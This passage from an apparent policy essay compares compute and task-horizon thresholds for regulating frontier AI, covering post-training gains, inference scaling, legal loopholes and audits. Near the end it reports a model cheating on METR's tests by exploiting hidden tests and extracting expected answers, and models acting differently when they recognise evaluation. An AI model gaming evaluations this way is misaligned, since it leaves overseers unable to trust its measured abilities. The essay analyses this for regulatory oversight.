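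An eight-hour threshold would soon have covered less advanced developers as well. If the best models have a task horizon of 40 hours, a model at eight hours is 2.3 doublings behind, or a little over eight months. The threshold therefore covers the newest models of any developer closer to the leaders than that, and a year from now it will cover those of developers up to about 20 months behind. Small models not built for long tasks might stay below the threshold for longer.

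Fixed compute and horizon thresholds both fall a year further behind the frontier every year. But a developer behind the frontier still has to pay for 10^25 operations to cross a compute threshold set at that level, however good its algorithms are, while it can reach an eight-hour horizon with less compute every year. The models that cross a horizon threshold will therefore include many cheap ones from small companies, and all of them will have the capability the law was meant to cover.

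### How to move a threshold

Lawmakers who want to put the adjustment in the law as a formula, so that developers can plan for it, first have to decide what to hold constant. The table starts from 10^25 FLOP and a task horizon of eight hours. It assumes that the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, that the compute of leading models quadruples every year, and that their horizons grow tenfold.

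| Years after adoption | FLOP, to keep the same capability | FLOP, to keep the same distance from the frontier | Horizon, to keep the same capability | Horizon, to keep the same distance from the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 1 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^25 | 8 hours | 80 hours |
| 2 | 1.25 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 8 hours | 800 hours |
| 3 | 4.4 × 10^23 | 6.4 × 10^26 | 8 hours | 8,000 hours |

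After two years the two compute formulas differ by a factor of 128. A law against fixed dangers, such as help with biological weapons, needs the formula that lowers the threshold over time. The AI Act's standard is the capability of the most advanced models, so the formula that raises the threshold fits it better. A task-horizon threshold needs no formula to keep marking the same capability, which is its great advantage here. Making it keep pace with the frontier is close to impossible, because 80 hours is already far beyond what METR's January suite can measure and 8,000 hours is about four years of full-time work.

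Indexing also compounds any mistake in the rate. If the true halving time is six months and the law uses eight, the compute threshold will be four times too high after four years. A regulator could re-estimate the rate every year, but developers would then lose much of the predictability that a formula was meant to provide.

Pretraining loss could replace the formula. Kaplan recounts that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed it as a basis for common limits on AI development. A loss threshold would reflect improvements in pretraining algorithms and data, which FLOP doesn't measure. But models at the threshold would still become more capable over time, because developers also improve models after pretraining. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that capability among open reasoning models with the same loss rises 52% as fast as it does among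 the best open models, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for closed models.

Another option is a threshold relative to the frontier. Kumar and Manning forecast that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run to date would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with a range of 6 to 35. This would suit a regulator with a fixed number of staff, but one company could change every other developer's duties by training a larger model. If the largest run used 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^26. A single run of 10^28 would raise it to 10^27, and the law would no longer cover models between the two thresholds, even though those models hadn't changed. Using the largest run of the previous year would make the change less abrupt and let developers know the threshold in advance, but the regulator would still have to learn the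 size of that run and publish a threshold from which rivals could calculate it.

Periodic revision leaves the threshold to officials, who can consider test results as well as trends. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the AI Act has no formula for updating its threshold, and that Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26 with regular reviews. But if a revision takes a year from proposal to effect, leading models will by then have four times the compute and ten times the horizon, so officials would have to set the threshold for models that don't exist yet.

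### Does raising a threshold free dangerous models?

Raising a threshold exempts models at least as capable as those it once covered. For compute thresholds, the effect is larger than the FLOP figures suggest, because training methods improve. Suppose the EU raised its threshold to 10^26 FLOP. A model trained today with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk. Yet if the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, that model would match one trained with more than 10^27 FLOP using 2023 methods. If a model trained with 10^25 FLOP was worth examining in 2023, there seems little reason to exempt this one.

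The best argument for raising the threshold is that a model's danger depends on the world as well as on the model. By the time a threshold rises, regulators may have tested dozens of models at the old level and found that they gave attackers little help. Software companies may have used similar models to find and fix flaws in their products. If anyone can already download an equally capable model, putting duties on one more developer adds little protection. And a regulator with 165 models to supervise may do a worse job on the ten that matter most.

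Raising the threshold works better for some dangers than for others. Defenders can patch software, but a model that helps a novice make a pathogen doesn't become safer because 50 others can do the same. If there are many such models, that is a reason for the regulator to hire more staff rather than exempt some of them. Officials should therefore raise a threshold only after tests have shown that models just above the old one are harmless, and they could keep light duties, such as notifying the regulator, at the old level. This is easier to justify with a task-horizon threshold, because the models exempted next year would have roughly the same software ability as those that passed the tests this year. With a compute threshold, the test results go out of date along with the threshold, because a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP next year will be more capable than the ones that passed.

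## Does either trigger register gains made after the main training run?

Developers keep improving a model after its main training run, and most of their methods use little compute. A cumulative compute count may therefore barely rise, even when it includes the compute used for an improvement. A horizon test detects any gain in software skill present on the day of the test, however much compute it took, but not later gains.

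| Source of gain | In a cumulative compute count? | In a horizon test? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning by the developer | Yes, but often under 1% of the total | Yes, if it comes before the test |
| Fine-tuning by somebody else | Rarely; in the EU only above a third of the original compute | Only if someone tests the modified model |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes; once about 1% of the total, now often much more | Yes |
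| Distillation from a stronger model | In the EU, writing the training text counts; training the stronger model does not | Yes |
| Scaffolds and tools | No | Yes, for the scaffolds that the tester tries |
| More inference compute | No | Yes, up to the test's token budget |

### Gains from further training

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, expressed such gains as equivalent increases in training compute. If an improved model trained with C operations scores as well as an unimproved one trained with C′, the "compute-equivalent gain" is C′ / C. Their figures are rough because they are based on other people's published results. Most of the techniques they reviewed improved scores on at least one benchmark by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and fine-tuning typically used less than 1%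 as much compute as the original run. Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 at maths and factual questions, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. The fine-tuning added roughly 0.1% to Toolformer's training compute.

Those gains were often narrow. The training that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT improved instruction-following as much as a more than 3,900-fold increase in training compute would have, but it brought no improvement on many other language benchmarks. A regulator couldn't simply multiply a model's training FLOP by its compute-equivalent gain, because the gain depends on which ability one measures.

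The EU counts fine-tuning differently depending on who does it. Under the Commission's guidelines, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) summarises them, anything the original provider does to a model, before or after release, adds to the same compute total. Outsiders come under the one-third rule described earlier, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that those who exceed it need only document the modification. Fine-tuning a model of 3 × 10^25 FLOP with 1% of its original compute takes 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about one thirty-third of what would trigger even that duty. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a law firm's commentary, reports cases in which institutions quickly changed an open-weight model's capabilities using far less than a third of the original compute.

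Reinforcement learning has produced broader gains. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compared OpenAI's o1, which was trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. GPT-4o would have needed about nine times its pre-training compute to match o1 on a benchmark of hard science questions. Across several benchmarks and model pairs, the central estimate was a tenfold gain, with a range from one to a hundred, and the extra training probably used less than 20% as much compute as pre-training. At those estimates, a base model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would reach at most 6 × 10^24 after the extra training, still well below the EU's threshold, but could score like a model trained with 5 × 10^25.

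Only part of that gain comes from training, because o1 also spends far more computation on each answer. Epoch AI compared two Claude models and split the gain roughly evenly between the training and the longer thinking, which for a tenfold gain means about threefold each. This split is uncertain because it assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

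The effect of additional reinforcement learning on the compute count depends on its share of the total. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. At that ratio, tripling post-training compute raises the total by 2%. Once the two are equal, tripling it doubles the total. Epoch AI cites an estimate that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every four months, which would take it from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months. The compute count was therefore least sensitive to reinforcement learning in the first year of reasoning models, and has probably become more sensitive since.

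GPT-5 dates from that first year. It outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding, and Epoch AI thinks it very likely took less training compute. OpenAI had found that it gained more from additional post-training on a smaller model than from additional pre-training, and competition left no time to do both at full scale. In Epoch AI's illustration, which uses round figures, $2 million of the new post-training let $20 million of pre-training match the results of $200 million. At the rental price used earlier for H100s, that would cut total training compute from about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the American threshold, to 1.6 × 10^25, which is just above the European one.

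OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, so both figures are uncertain. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* gives GPT-4.5 a low-precision estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If that is right, GPT-5 was below 10^26 when it came out, and a law like California's would not have treated it as a frontier model. The comparison leaves out OpenAI's experiments, which probably made GPT-5 the more expensive model to develop, and any larger model used to generate GPT-5's training data.

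A horizon test would almost certainly have ranked the two models the other way round, with GPT-5 above GPT-4.5. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than the smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. METR estimated a horizon of 59 minutes for that model's successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5.

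Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the output of a stronger one, can take even less compute. Davidson and colleagues estimated that training on a large model's detailed explanations improved a small model as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have, while using only about 2.5% more compute. As with other synthetic text, the EU's count would include the compute used to generate those explanations but not the compute used to train the large model.

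Developers can also train a model to reproduce the results it gets with more inference compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) explains how DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero. The network proposed moves, a search program ran it thousands of times to find better ones, and DeepMind then trained the network to predict the result of the search. The network started with random moves, and after 40 days of repeating this process it could play at about the level of a human professional without any search. Ord thinks the same process might work for language models but might also stall early. If it does work, the EU's count would include the computation, since it all happens before training ends, but would not include the same computation if a customer did it afterwards.

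### Gains from scaffolds and inference

No compute threshold takes account of what happens when people use a model. *Beyond Training*, a September survey (Ansari, 2026), found no duties attached to inference in the AI Act, Executive Order 14110 or the UK's emerging code of practice. The list is short, but adding California's and New York's laws wouldn't change the result.

A horizon test always involves a scaffold, so it matters whether the tester has picked a good one. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the progress in late 2025 came from better scaffolds, chiefly Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and that METR missed it by using its own. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested this claim. Across many resamples of the results, Claude Code beat METR's simple scaffold 50.7% of the time with Claude Opus 4.5, so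 neither was clearly better. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's scaffold only 14.5% of the time.

METR attributes the result to companies having built these products for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering further help to a user who didn't exist. So the result holds for a model working alone, and a skilled person using Claude Code might get more out of the same model. The result also compares competent scaffolds with each other, and moving from plain prompting to a competent scaffold can bring a much larger gain. Davidson and colleagues estimated that one early agent's gain on a programming benchmark was equivalent to a more than tenfold increase in training compute, though the agent used about 80 times as much inference.

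The evidence on inference compute is newer and more mixed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), raised the token budget on several benchmarks far above the usual level and let models submit answers repeatedly.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Raised to | Average gain in percentage points |
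|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level maths) | 1 million tokens | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (clinical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is based on 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points is between one and two problems per model. The small gains in software are consistent with METR's finding that Opus 4.5's preliminary horizon barely changed when METR raised its budget in Claude Code from 8 million tokens to 32 million. Software budgets were already large, and most of the benefit seems to come within the first 10 million tokens or so.

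In hacking, by contrast, the measured horizon depends heavily on the token budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated 80% horizons on a suite of narrow cyber tasks. The best models had a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million, so the budget alone would determine whether they crossed an eight-hour threshold. The larger budget also made the trend over the past year look about 60% steeper, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens.

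Feedback seems to explain part of the difference between domains, because an agent that can test an exploit can tell when to try something else. McFadyen and colleagues found that on Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct, and 9 points when it wasn't. An attacker usually finds out whether a break-in has worked, so a test that allows only one attempt, with no feedback, could understate the danger considerably.

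Some of this gain comes from letting models finish long tasks, rather than from extra ability. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that longer tasks need more tokens for the same reason they need more human hours. AISI found roughly that relationship in both software and hacking. One simulated attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it on fewer than 30 million tokens. A small budget stops such an attempt partway. The distinction hardly matters for a legal test, since an attacker can also give the model enough tokens to finish.

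The sample clause set out earlier tells the tester to raise the budget until doubling it adds less than 10% to the horizon. AISI's figures imply that each doubling between 2.5 and 50 million tokens added:

(14 / 2)^(1 / log₂ 20) ≈ 1.57

or 57%. A hacking version of the clause would have forced the tester well past 50 million tokens, with no guarantee of ever stopping. METR (2026) makes the general point that a score "at the plateau" has no clear meaning if performance never levels off. The clause would need a spending limit as well, perhaps set at what a well-funded criminal group could pay for one attack.

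Cost does not justify small token budgets on tasks of a few hours. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports an average cost of about $10 a run, and a maximum of $60, with a limit of 50 million tokens. Week-long tasks would cost much more, because AISI expects them to take billions of tokens. Scaling these costs in proportion gives $400 to $2,400 for a run of 2 billion tokens. Six runs on each of 30 such tasks would cost between $72,000 and $432,000, and the agency would have to pay that for every model.

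### Is training compute still a useful filter?

Ord's case against compute thresholds starts from a rule of thumb. Multiplying inference compute by ten often improves results about as much as multiplying pre-training compute by somewhere between three and ten. If k is the factor by which a user scales up inference, a model with training compute C performs roughly like one with:

C × k^0.7

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference would then perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Ord's example uses the rounder figure of 10^27. The model would be below every general threshold now in force, even though it performed like a model above all of them.

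Using 10,000 times as much inference compute for every user would be prohibitively expensive, but using it for a few important tasks is cheap. Suppose an ordinary answer takes 1,000 tokens from a model with 100 billion active parameters. Scaling that up 10,000 times takes 2 × 10^18 FLOP, or about an hour and a half on one H100, which costs roughly $3. A company that did this for a billion customer questions would pay $3 billion, while an attacker with a hundred targets would pay $300.

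In Ord's view, counting inference compute toward the legal threshold would not solve the problem, because whether a model met the threshold would then depend partly on how people used it. The law would cover the same weights for one customer but not for another.

Ord also named the argument's main limit: many methods of using more inference stop helping after a while. More recent evidence shows that the stopping point depends on the model. AISI found that models from November 2025 onwards could make good use of inference budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, while older ones gained less. Nobody has shown that a 10^24 model given 10,000 times the inference can match a 10^27 one, and an old or weak model probably can't.

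Caputo (2025) raised a similar worry in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, starting from a possible slowdown in pre-training. Developers seemed to be running short of good training text, and several had reportedly been disappointed by their largest runs. If pre-training reached a limit, the leaders would stop extending their lead, chips would get cheaper, and many more companies would reach the same level, the "pretraining frontier". They would then compete through reasoning and other methods that a FLOP count measures poorly. Regulators would lose the short list of big companies that had made compute thresholds practical.

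Caputo raised this as a possibility, and a hard ceiling now looks unlikely. The losses of OpenAI's base models fell faster in 2026 than in any earlier period for which OpenAI has published data. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year. The crowding may happen anyway, since more and more companies can afford 10^25 FLOP.

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that the models trained with the most compute are still the ones to worry about, even after later improvements to other models. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published soon after the veto of SB 1047, argued that the leading language models had consistently been those with the most compute, so new dangers would probably appear in such models first. Davidson and colleagues provide some evidence for this, reporting that several techniques, such as asking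 a model to reason step by step, helped large models more than small ones or worked only on large ones. On this view, post-training and inference widen the gap between large and small models, and a compute threshold still separates them.

AISI's results are weaker support than they look, because they show that newer models gain more from inference, and newer models don't always use more training compute, as GPT-5 illustrates. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, while larger models such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth did not clearly beat their rivals. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 Turbo, a close relative of GPT-4, at 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and three times that is 6.6 × 10^25. So for much of that period, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have covered the leading models, while one of 10^26 would have missed most of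 them.

The reply also says little about what happens after a capability first appears. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that open models small enough for a personal computer match the frontier's capabilities in less than a year. A model with 30 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, takes:

6 × (3 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP

Benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small models that learn from stronger ones, and these models could still do worse on long tasks. But if a small model gains even most of a stronger model's ability this way, last year's frontier capability becomes available below both thresholds. Training compute is a reasonable guide to where a dangerous ability will first appear, at least with a threshold near 10^25, but a poor guide to who will have it a year later.

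### A horizon goes out of date

A task horizon describes a model with a particular scaffold and token budget on a particular date. Noise can make the estimate too high, but otherwise it is a lower bound on what the model could do if used as well as possible. The horizon achievable with the same weights can only rise as people find better ways to use them.

Token budgets will rise too. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026. If the budget for an ordinary task grew as fast, it would go from 2.5 million tokens to about 50 million in two years, the same increase that raised AISI's task-horizon estimate from 2 hours to 14. A model that was judged harmless at the smaller budget would then need reassessment, even though nobody had modified it.

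With a closed model, the developer controls further training, can limit how many tokens a customer uses, and can withdraw the model if a later test goes badly. The developer can do none of these things once the weights are public. Fine-tuning at 1% of the cost of a 10^25 run comes to about $140,000, and some of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed cost less than 0.01%, or $1,400. METR compared scaffolds without changing the weights, so its results don't show how far outsiders could raise a model's horizon by training it further.

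Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, so that safeguards begin at a lower level of capability than the one that seems dangerous today. If the danger starts at a horizon of 16 hours and a model's horizon might double before the next test, the horizon trigger should be set at 8 hours. An open-weight model needs a larger buffer to cover every improvement that anyone makes for as long as people use the model. The tester should also try fine-tuning it before release, as an outsider would.

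METR's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report* also allowed for later gains by projecting the trend six months ahead, though METR warned that it could not rule out a break in the trend, for example from an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in compute. A regulator relying on such a forecast would want a new test after six months, or sooner if either of those things happened.

Testing every model on a fixed schedule would take a lot of work. If there are 165 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2028, as Kumar and Manning's median forecast has it, testing each one twice a year would mean 330 tests. At a week and a half per test, that is nearly 500 weeks of work, or a year's work for about ten teams. Most of it would be wasted, because a model already above the threshold has the same duties whatever the result of a new test, and a model with a horizon of ten minutes is unlikely to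 reach eight hours through a better scaffold.

The agency could limit regular retests to models that scored just below the trigger, for example between two and eight hours. Leading developers' new models now move through that range in about seven months, so each developer would have only a few models in it at a time. Retesting every six months is a sensible starting point, though there is too little evidence on how fast a given model improves to justify any exact interval.

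Some changes to a model should prompt a test before the next scheduled one. A developer that takes a model just below the threshold and gives it more reinforcement learning, new tools or a much larger token allowance has in effect released a different product, and the law could require a test before customers get it. Products change every week, however, so a full test each time is impractical. The developer could run a short check on a fixed sample of tasks and order a full test only if the result rose by more than a set amount. AISI is working on ways to predict high-budget results from lower-budget runs, which would make such checks more reliable.

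Responsibility for improvements by outsiders is harder to assign. A law could hold whoever raises an open model's horizon above eight hours responsible, but that person may be a student who doesn't know the horizon and can't measure it. The agency could find out more easily by trying each important new scaffold or fine-tuning method on a few open models below the threshold, then retesting the rest if those improved sharply. By then it would be too late to recall the weights, but the agency could still warn the people who have to defend against the model and require more of the developer's next release.

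## How could a developer stay under each threshold?

A developer can end up below a threshold by planning its model that way, misreporting a number, or making an honest mistake. A company that trains with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP to stay under the EU's threshold of 10^25 has broken no rule, so the only remedy is to change the rule. Misreporting calls for audits and fines. If a company forgot to count the compute it used to write synthetic data, a corrected figure is usually enough, and a large fine might discourage other companies from reporting their own mistakes.

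### Legal gaps in compute thresholds

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four techniques a developer could use to stay below a threshold legally. Each technique saves training compute or adds capability with little extra training compute. The paper was written before President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 and before California passed SB 53.

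| Technique | Estimated saving in training compute | Proposed fix |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model that is below the threshold | None given | Count the fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute |
| Reusing a model, for example by training a new one on its output | Up to about 10 times | Cover every model whose "teacher" is above the threshold, or make the threshold ten times lower |
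| Expanding a trained model with new parameters | 20% to 76% | Lower the threshold to a half or a fifth |
| Using far more inference compute | About 100 times; 1,000 to 10,000 times in maths and coding | Convert the extra inference into training compute and add it to the total |

Pistillo and Villalobos don't want to count all fine-tuning, because so many people do it. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, already listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama. They looked instead for the smallest amount of extra training that detectably improves a model. In the scaling law they use, loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.15, and they treat a 2% fall in loss as the smallest reliable improvement. The compute must then grow by a factor of:

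0.98^(−1 / 0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is 14.4% more compute, which they round up to 15%. The exemption creates a small gap, because a developer could pre-train with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and fine-tune with 1.2 × 10^25, which is 13% of the original. The total is 1.02 × 10^26, but the fine-tuning wouldn't count, so the model would stay below the American threshold. The EU and California now count all of a developer's own fine-tuning and treat fine-tuning by outsiders separately, which spares hobbyists without needing the exemption.

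Model reuse is harder to deal with. Suppose a company trains a large model above the threshold, never sells it, and uses it to teach a smaller model that it does sell. Pistillo and Villalobos call the large model "incognito" and note that the plan's success depends on whether regulators look at unreleased models. In California, training the large model would make the company a frontier developer. But it would owe no transparency report on the small one, because the state requires that report only when a developer releases a new frontier model.

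Covering every model with a teacher above the threshold would close this gap, but it would also regulate a university that trained a tiny model on text from a leading chatbot. A narrower rule could cover a small model only if the same company or an affiliate had also trained its teacher. That would stop developers from avoiding the threshold by distilling their own models, but capability could still spread through distillation from a rival's model.

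The evidence for the alternative fix, a threshold ten times lower for reused models, is weak. The factor of ten is based partly on distilled models that are about ten times smaller than their teachers, but these smaller models may also be less capable. When Pistillo and Villalobos compare distilled and ordinary models at equal performance, the best distilled models use 60% less compute, a reduction by a factor of 2.5.

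In model expansion, a developer trains a small model, adds untrained parameters and continues training. The larger model learns faster because part of it is already trained. Counting the compute from both stages prevents a developer from staying under a threshold just by splitting the training. For example, 6 × 10^24 FLOP for the small model and 5 × 10^24 for the expansion add up to 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold. The combined count doesn't correct for the compute saved by faster learning, so Pistillo and Villalobos would also lower the threshold for expanded models.

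Special thresholds of this kind would be hard to run. If the discounts multiply, a model that is both distilled and expanded could have a threshold as low as:

10^25 × 0.1 × 0.24 = 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP

Separate compute thresholds for particular training techniques would give developers a reason to hide which techniques they had used, and new techniques would keep appearing. A regulator worried about training that needs less compute would do better to lower the general threshold.

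The proposed fix for inference has the problem Ord identified, which is that customers as well as developers decide how much inference compute a model uses. Pistillo and Villalobos see two other difficulties. Shifting compute to inference makes every request more expensive, so few developers may do it to avoid a law. And in maths and coding, extra inference could make up for so much training that regulators would have to watch hundreds of small models.

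An early draft of California's SB 1047 would have closed most of these gaps by covering any model reasonably expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 FLOP. This clause would have turned the compute threshold into a capability test for any model below 10^26 FLOP, and the final bill left it out. Transformer called this sort of clause "a bit of a fudge" but said fudges were sometimes necessary.

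### Stopping just short, or hiding a run

Designing a model to fall just below a threshold costs very little. Suppose a developer cuts a planned run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP by 10%, to 9.9 × 10^24. Under the same scaling law, its loss is higher by a factor of:

0.9^(−0.15) ≈ 1.016

A 1.6% increase is less than the 2% that Pistillo and Villalobos consider reliably detectable. But this only works for a developer that was already going to be near the threshold. A company that wants to train with 10^27 FLOP would have to cut its compute by 99% to stay below the EU's threshold of 10^25, and it could not then hope to match its rivals. The law therefore misses only a few models that are nearly identical to the weakest ones it covers, which seems tolerable given how roughly lawmakers chose the threshold.

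It would also be hard to prove that a developer had stayed below the threshold on purpose. OpenAI probably had technical and commercial reasons for using less training compute on GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5, but a regulator who saw only the compute totals couldn't tell that decision apart from an attempt to avoid a law.

Hiding a whole training run is much harder. Transformer argued in 2024 that secretly training a frontier model was "vanishingly unlikely", because a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars and then lie to the government with a good chance of getting caught. This argument is convincing for the largest runs, but less so for a run of 10^25 FLOP, which costs about $14 million at the rental price used earlier and could be done on 2,000 H100s in about five months.

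Whether a developer would lie also depends on what it would gain. In the EU, a large company that lied would risk a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover to avoid some tests, reports and security measures. A start-up close to bankruptcy might be more willing to take that risk. A licensing law would tempt both more, because hiding a training run could let a company sell a product that officials might otherwise block.

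A developer seems more likely to understate the compute used in a run the regulator knows about than to hide a run entirely. If the law excludes abandoned experiments, a developer could label the first third of a training run an abandoned experiment, then continue from the saved parameters and report the rest as a new run. An auditor could detect this by checking whether the second run started from random parameters, as a new run would.

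### Horizon scores that are too low or too high

A horizon trigger would give developers a reason to score low, because a low score would exempt them from the law. So far, they have mainly had reasons to score high, since high scores impress customers and investors. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* calls METR's chart of horizons "Exhibit A" for the exponential growth of AI capabilities. Given those past incentives, testers have more experience with inflated scores than with deflated ones.

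A company's voluntary safety policy can create some pressure in the other direction. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an unpublished version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. The case shows how much room a company has to choose its wording when an uncertain estimate is close to a limit, though it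 doesn't show that Anthropic misreported anything. Horizon estimates are at least as uncertain.

A developer that wanted a low horizon score could give the tester too little time or help. METR had relatively little time with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 2025, and said that more elicitation would probably have raised their scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it had access for ten business days and used five tasks. That was enough for a preliminary judgment about AI research, but METR was not checking the model against any threshold. AISI's results on hacking tasks showed that a small token budget can also lower the score.

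Safeguards can lower a model's score even when the developer isn't trying to avoid the law. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on about half of METR's tasks between 4 and 16 hours long, but on only about a quarter of those between 2 and 4 hours, which were mostly cybersecurity tasks. This may be because Anthropic had held back the model's hacking skills, which are dangerous. If a model can do a task but refuses, the test should still count the ability, since someone may find a way around the refusal. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol alongside the final one, and a horizon law could require every developer to supply a version without refusals.

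A model may also perform differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this among the limits of testing only the finished model.

A developer could raise a model's score by training it on tasks similar to those in the test. METR's original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the leading models of 2025 were improving, so passing two more of them would raise a model's success rate there by 14 percentage points. Training on security exercises and machine-learning code could achieve that even if the developer never saw a test task. The model would get better at that kind of work, so this isn't cheating, but the horizon would exaggerate its ability at other software work.

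Cheating by the model itself caused a much larger problem in June. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on its standard scaffold. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions included hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

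eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that Sol's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. The higher figure is far beyond what the test suite can measure reliably. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the gap between the two figures equals more than 16 months of progress. The sample clause would cover the model either way because both figures are above eight hours, but under a 16-hour threshold, coverage would depend entirely on how METR scored cheating.

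METR normally counts cheating as failure, which prevents inflated scores. Under a legal trigger, however, this would reward a developer whose model cheats a lot, because a run with cheating counts as a failure even if the model could have done the task honestly. METR thinks the prompts in the scaffold can affect how often a model cheats, so a developer that supplied the scaffold could influence the result. The tester should close the loophole and run the task again, and count a failure only if the model then fails honestly or keeps finding new ways to cheat. This would take longer, and with a model like Sol the tester might have to repeat a large part of the suite.

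Developers want to advertise capable models, so a regulator can check a reported task horizon against the developer's marketing. If a developer reports a horizon of six hours and then advertises a model that completes two-day projects, the agency has grounds to retest the model with the set-up from the advertisement. Regulators can't check training compute this way, because companies seldom advertise it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive facts that the company can't share publicly.

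### What an auditor could check afterwards

An audit needs a definite claim to check, and a declared FLOP total or task horizon would at least be a standardised one. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that someone could cleanly verify, and that good results on alignment benchmarks may only mean that training taught the models to game them.

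To check a FLOP total, an auditor could start with cloud bills, or with purchase records if the developer owns its chips. These show the most compute the developer could have used. Electricity bills give a rougher upper limit. If each chip and its share of the cooling draws about a kilowatt, 10,000 H100s draw 10 megawatts, which would be hard to notice at a data centre that uses several hundred. None of these records shows whether the chips were used to train a model or to serve customers. To find that out, the auditor needs the logs of the software that assigns work to chips, which the developer holds.

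Staff can testify about what a large training run was for, since dozens of people may work on it and some of them will know. Their evidence also helps to show whether a wrong compute total was deliberate or a mistake. An email telling engineers to call a run an experiment, for example, would be evidence of intent, while a recount would show only that the total was wrong.

An auditor can check a reported horizon by repeating the test on a saved copy of the model. If an independent tester measures a horizon of 15 hours for a model whose developer reported six, the first test was inadequate but not necessarily dishonest, because elicitation takes skill and even a careful tester can miss something. The developer's own files could provide stronger evidence of dishonesty, for example if they showed that its engineers used a much better scaffold every day than the one it gave the tester.

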